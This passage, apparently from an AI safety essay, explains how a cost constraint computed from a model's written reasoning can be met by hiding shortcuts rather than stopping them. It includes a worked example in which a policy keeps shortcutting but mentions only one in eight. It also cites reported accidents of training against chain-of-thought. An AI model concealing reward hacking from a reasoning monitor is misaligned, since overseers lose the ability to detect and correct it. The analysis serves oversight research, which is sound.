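A separate cost with a limit would not have prevented this if Google had computed the cost from the same reasoning. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 40 per cent of tasks and mentions it 90 per cent of the time. A cost that counts mentioned shortcuts is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the limit is 0.05, the model can meet it in two ways:

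- It can take shortcuts in only 5.6 per cent of tasks, and lose the reward that the others earned.
- It can keep taking them in 40 per cent of tasks but mention only one in eight, and lose no reward.

The second policy is the better solution to the constrained problem because it has the higher return. The multiplier would rise while the model still mentioned too many shortcuts and could fall again once the model stopped doing so. The designer would then see a low cost and a small multiplier, as they would if the model had become honest.

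The other formulations have the same weakness if they use the same text. A shield that rejects reasoning about shortcuts still allows shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention, and a no-worsening test would check only that mentions of shortcuts had not increased.

The danger is smaller when the text itself is the harm. A chatbot that gives instructions for making a weapon can lower an accurate cost only by changing the instructions. But a model can often leave something out of its written reasoning and still do the same thing.

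One remedy is to measure shortcuts in the finished solution and keep the reasoning out of the training signal, so that the reasoning remains useful as a separate check. Dragan and Popa cite the accidental run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, likewise says that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning, even if they lose some performance.

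Keeping the two apart has proved difficult. Redwood Research reports in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in about 8 per cent of training episodes, at least the second such accident at the company. It adds that Anthropic's case that the model was safe did not rely much on monitoring the reasoning.
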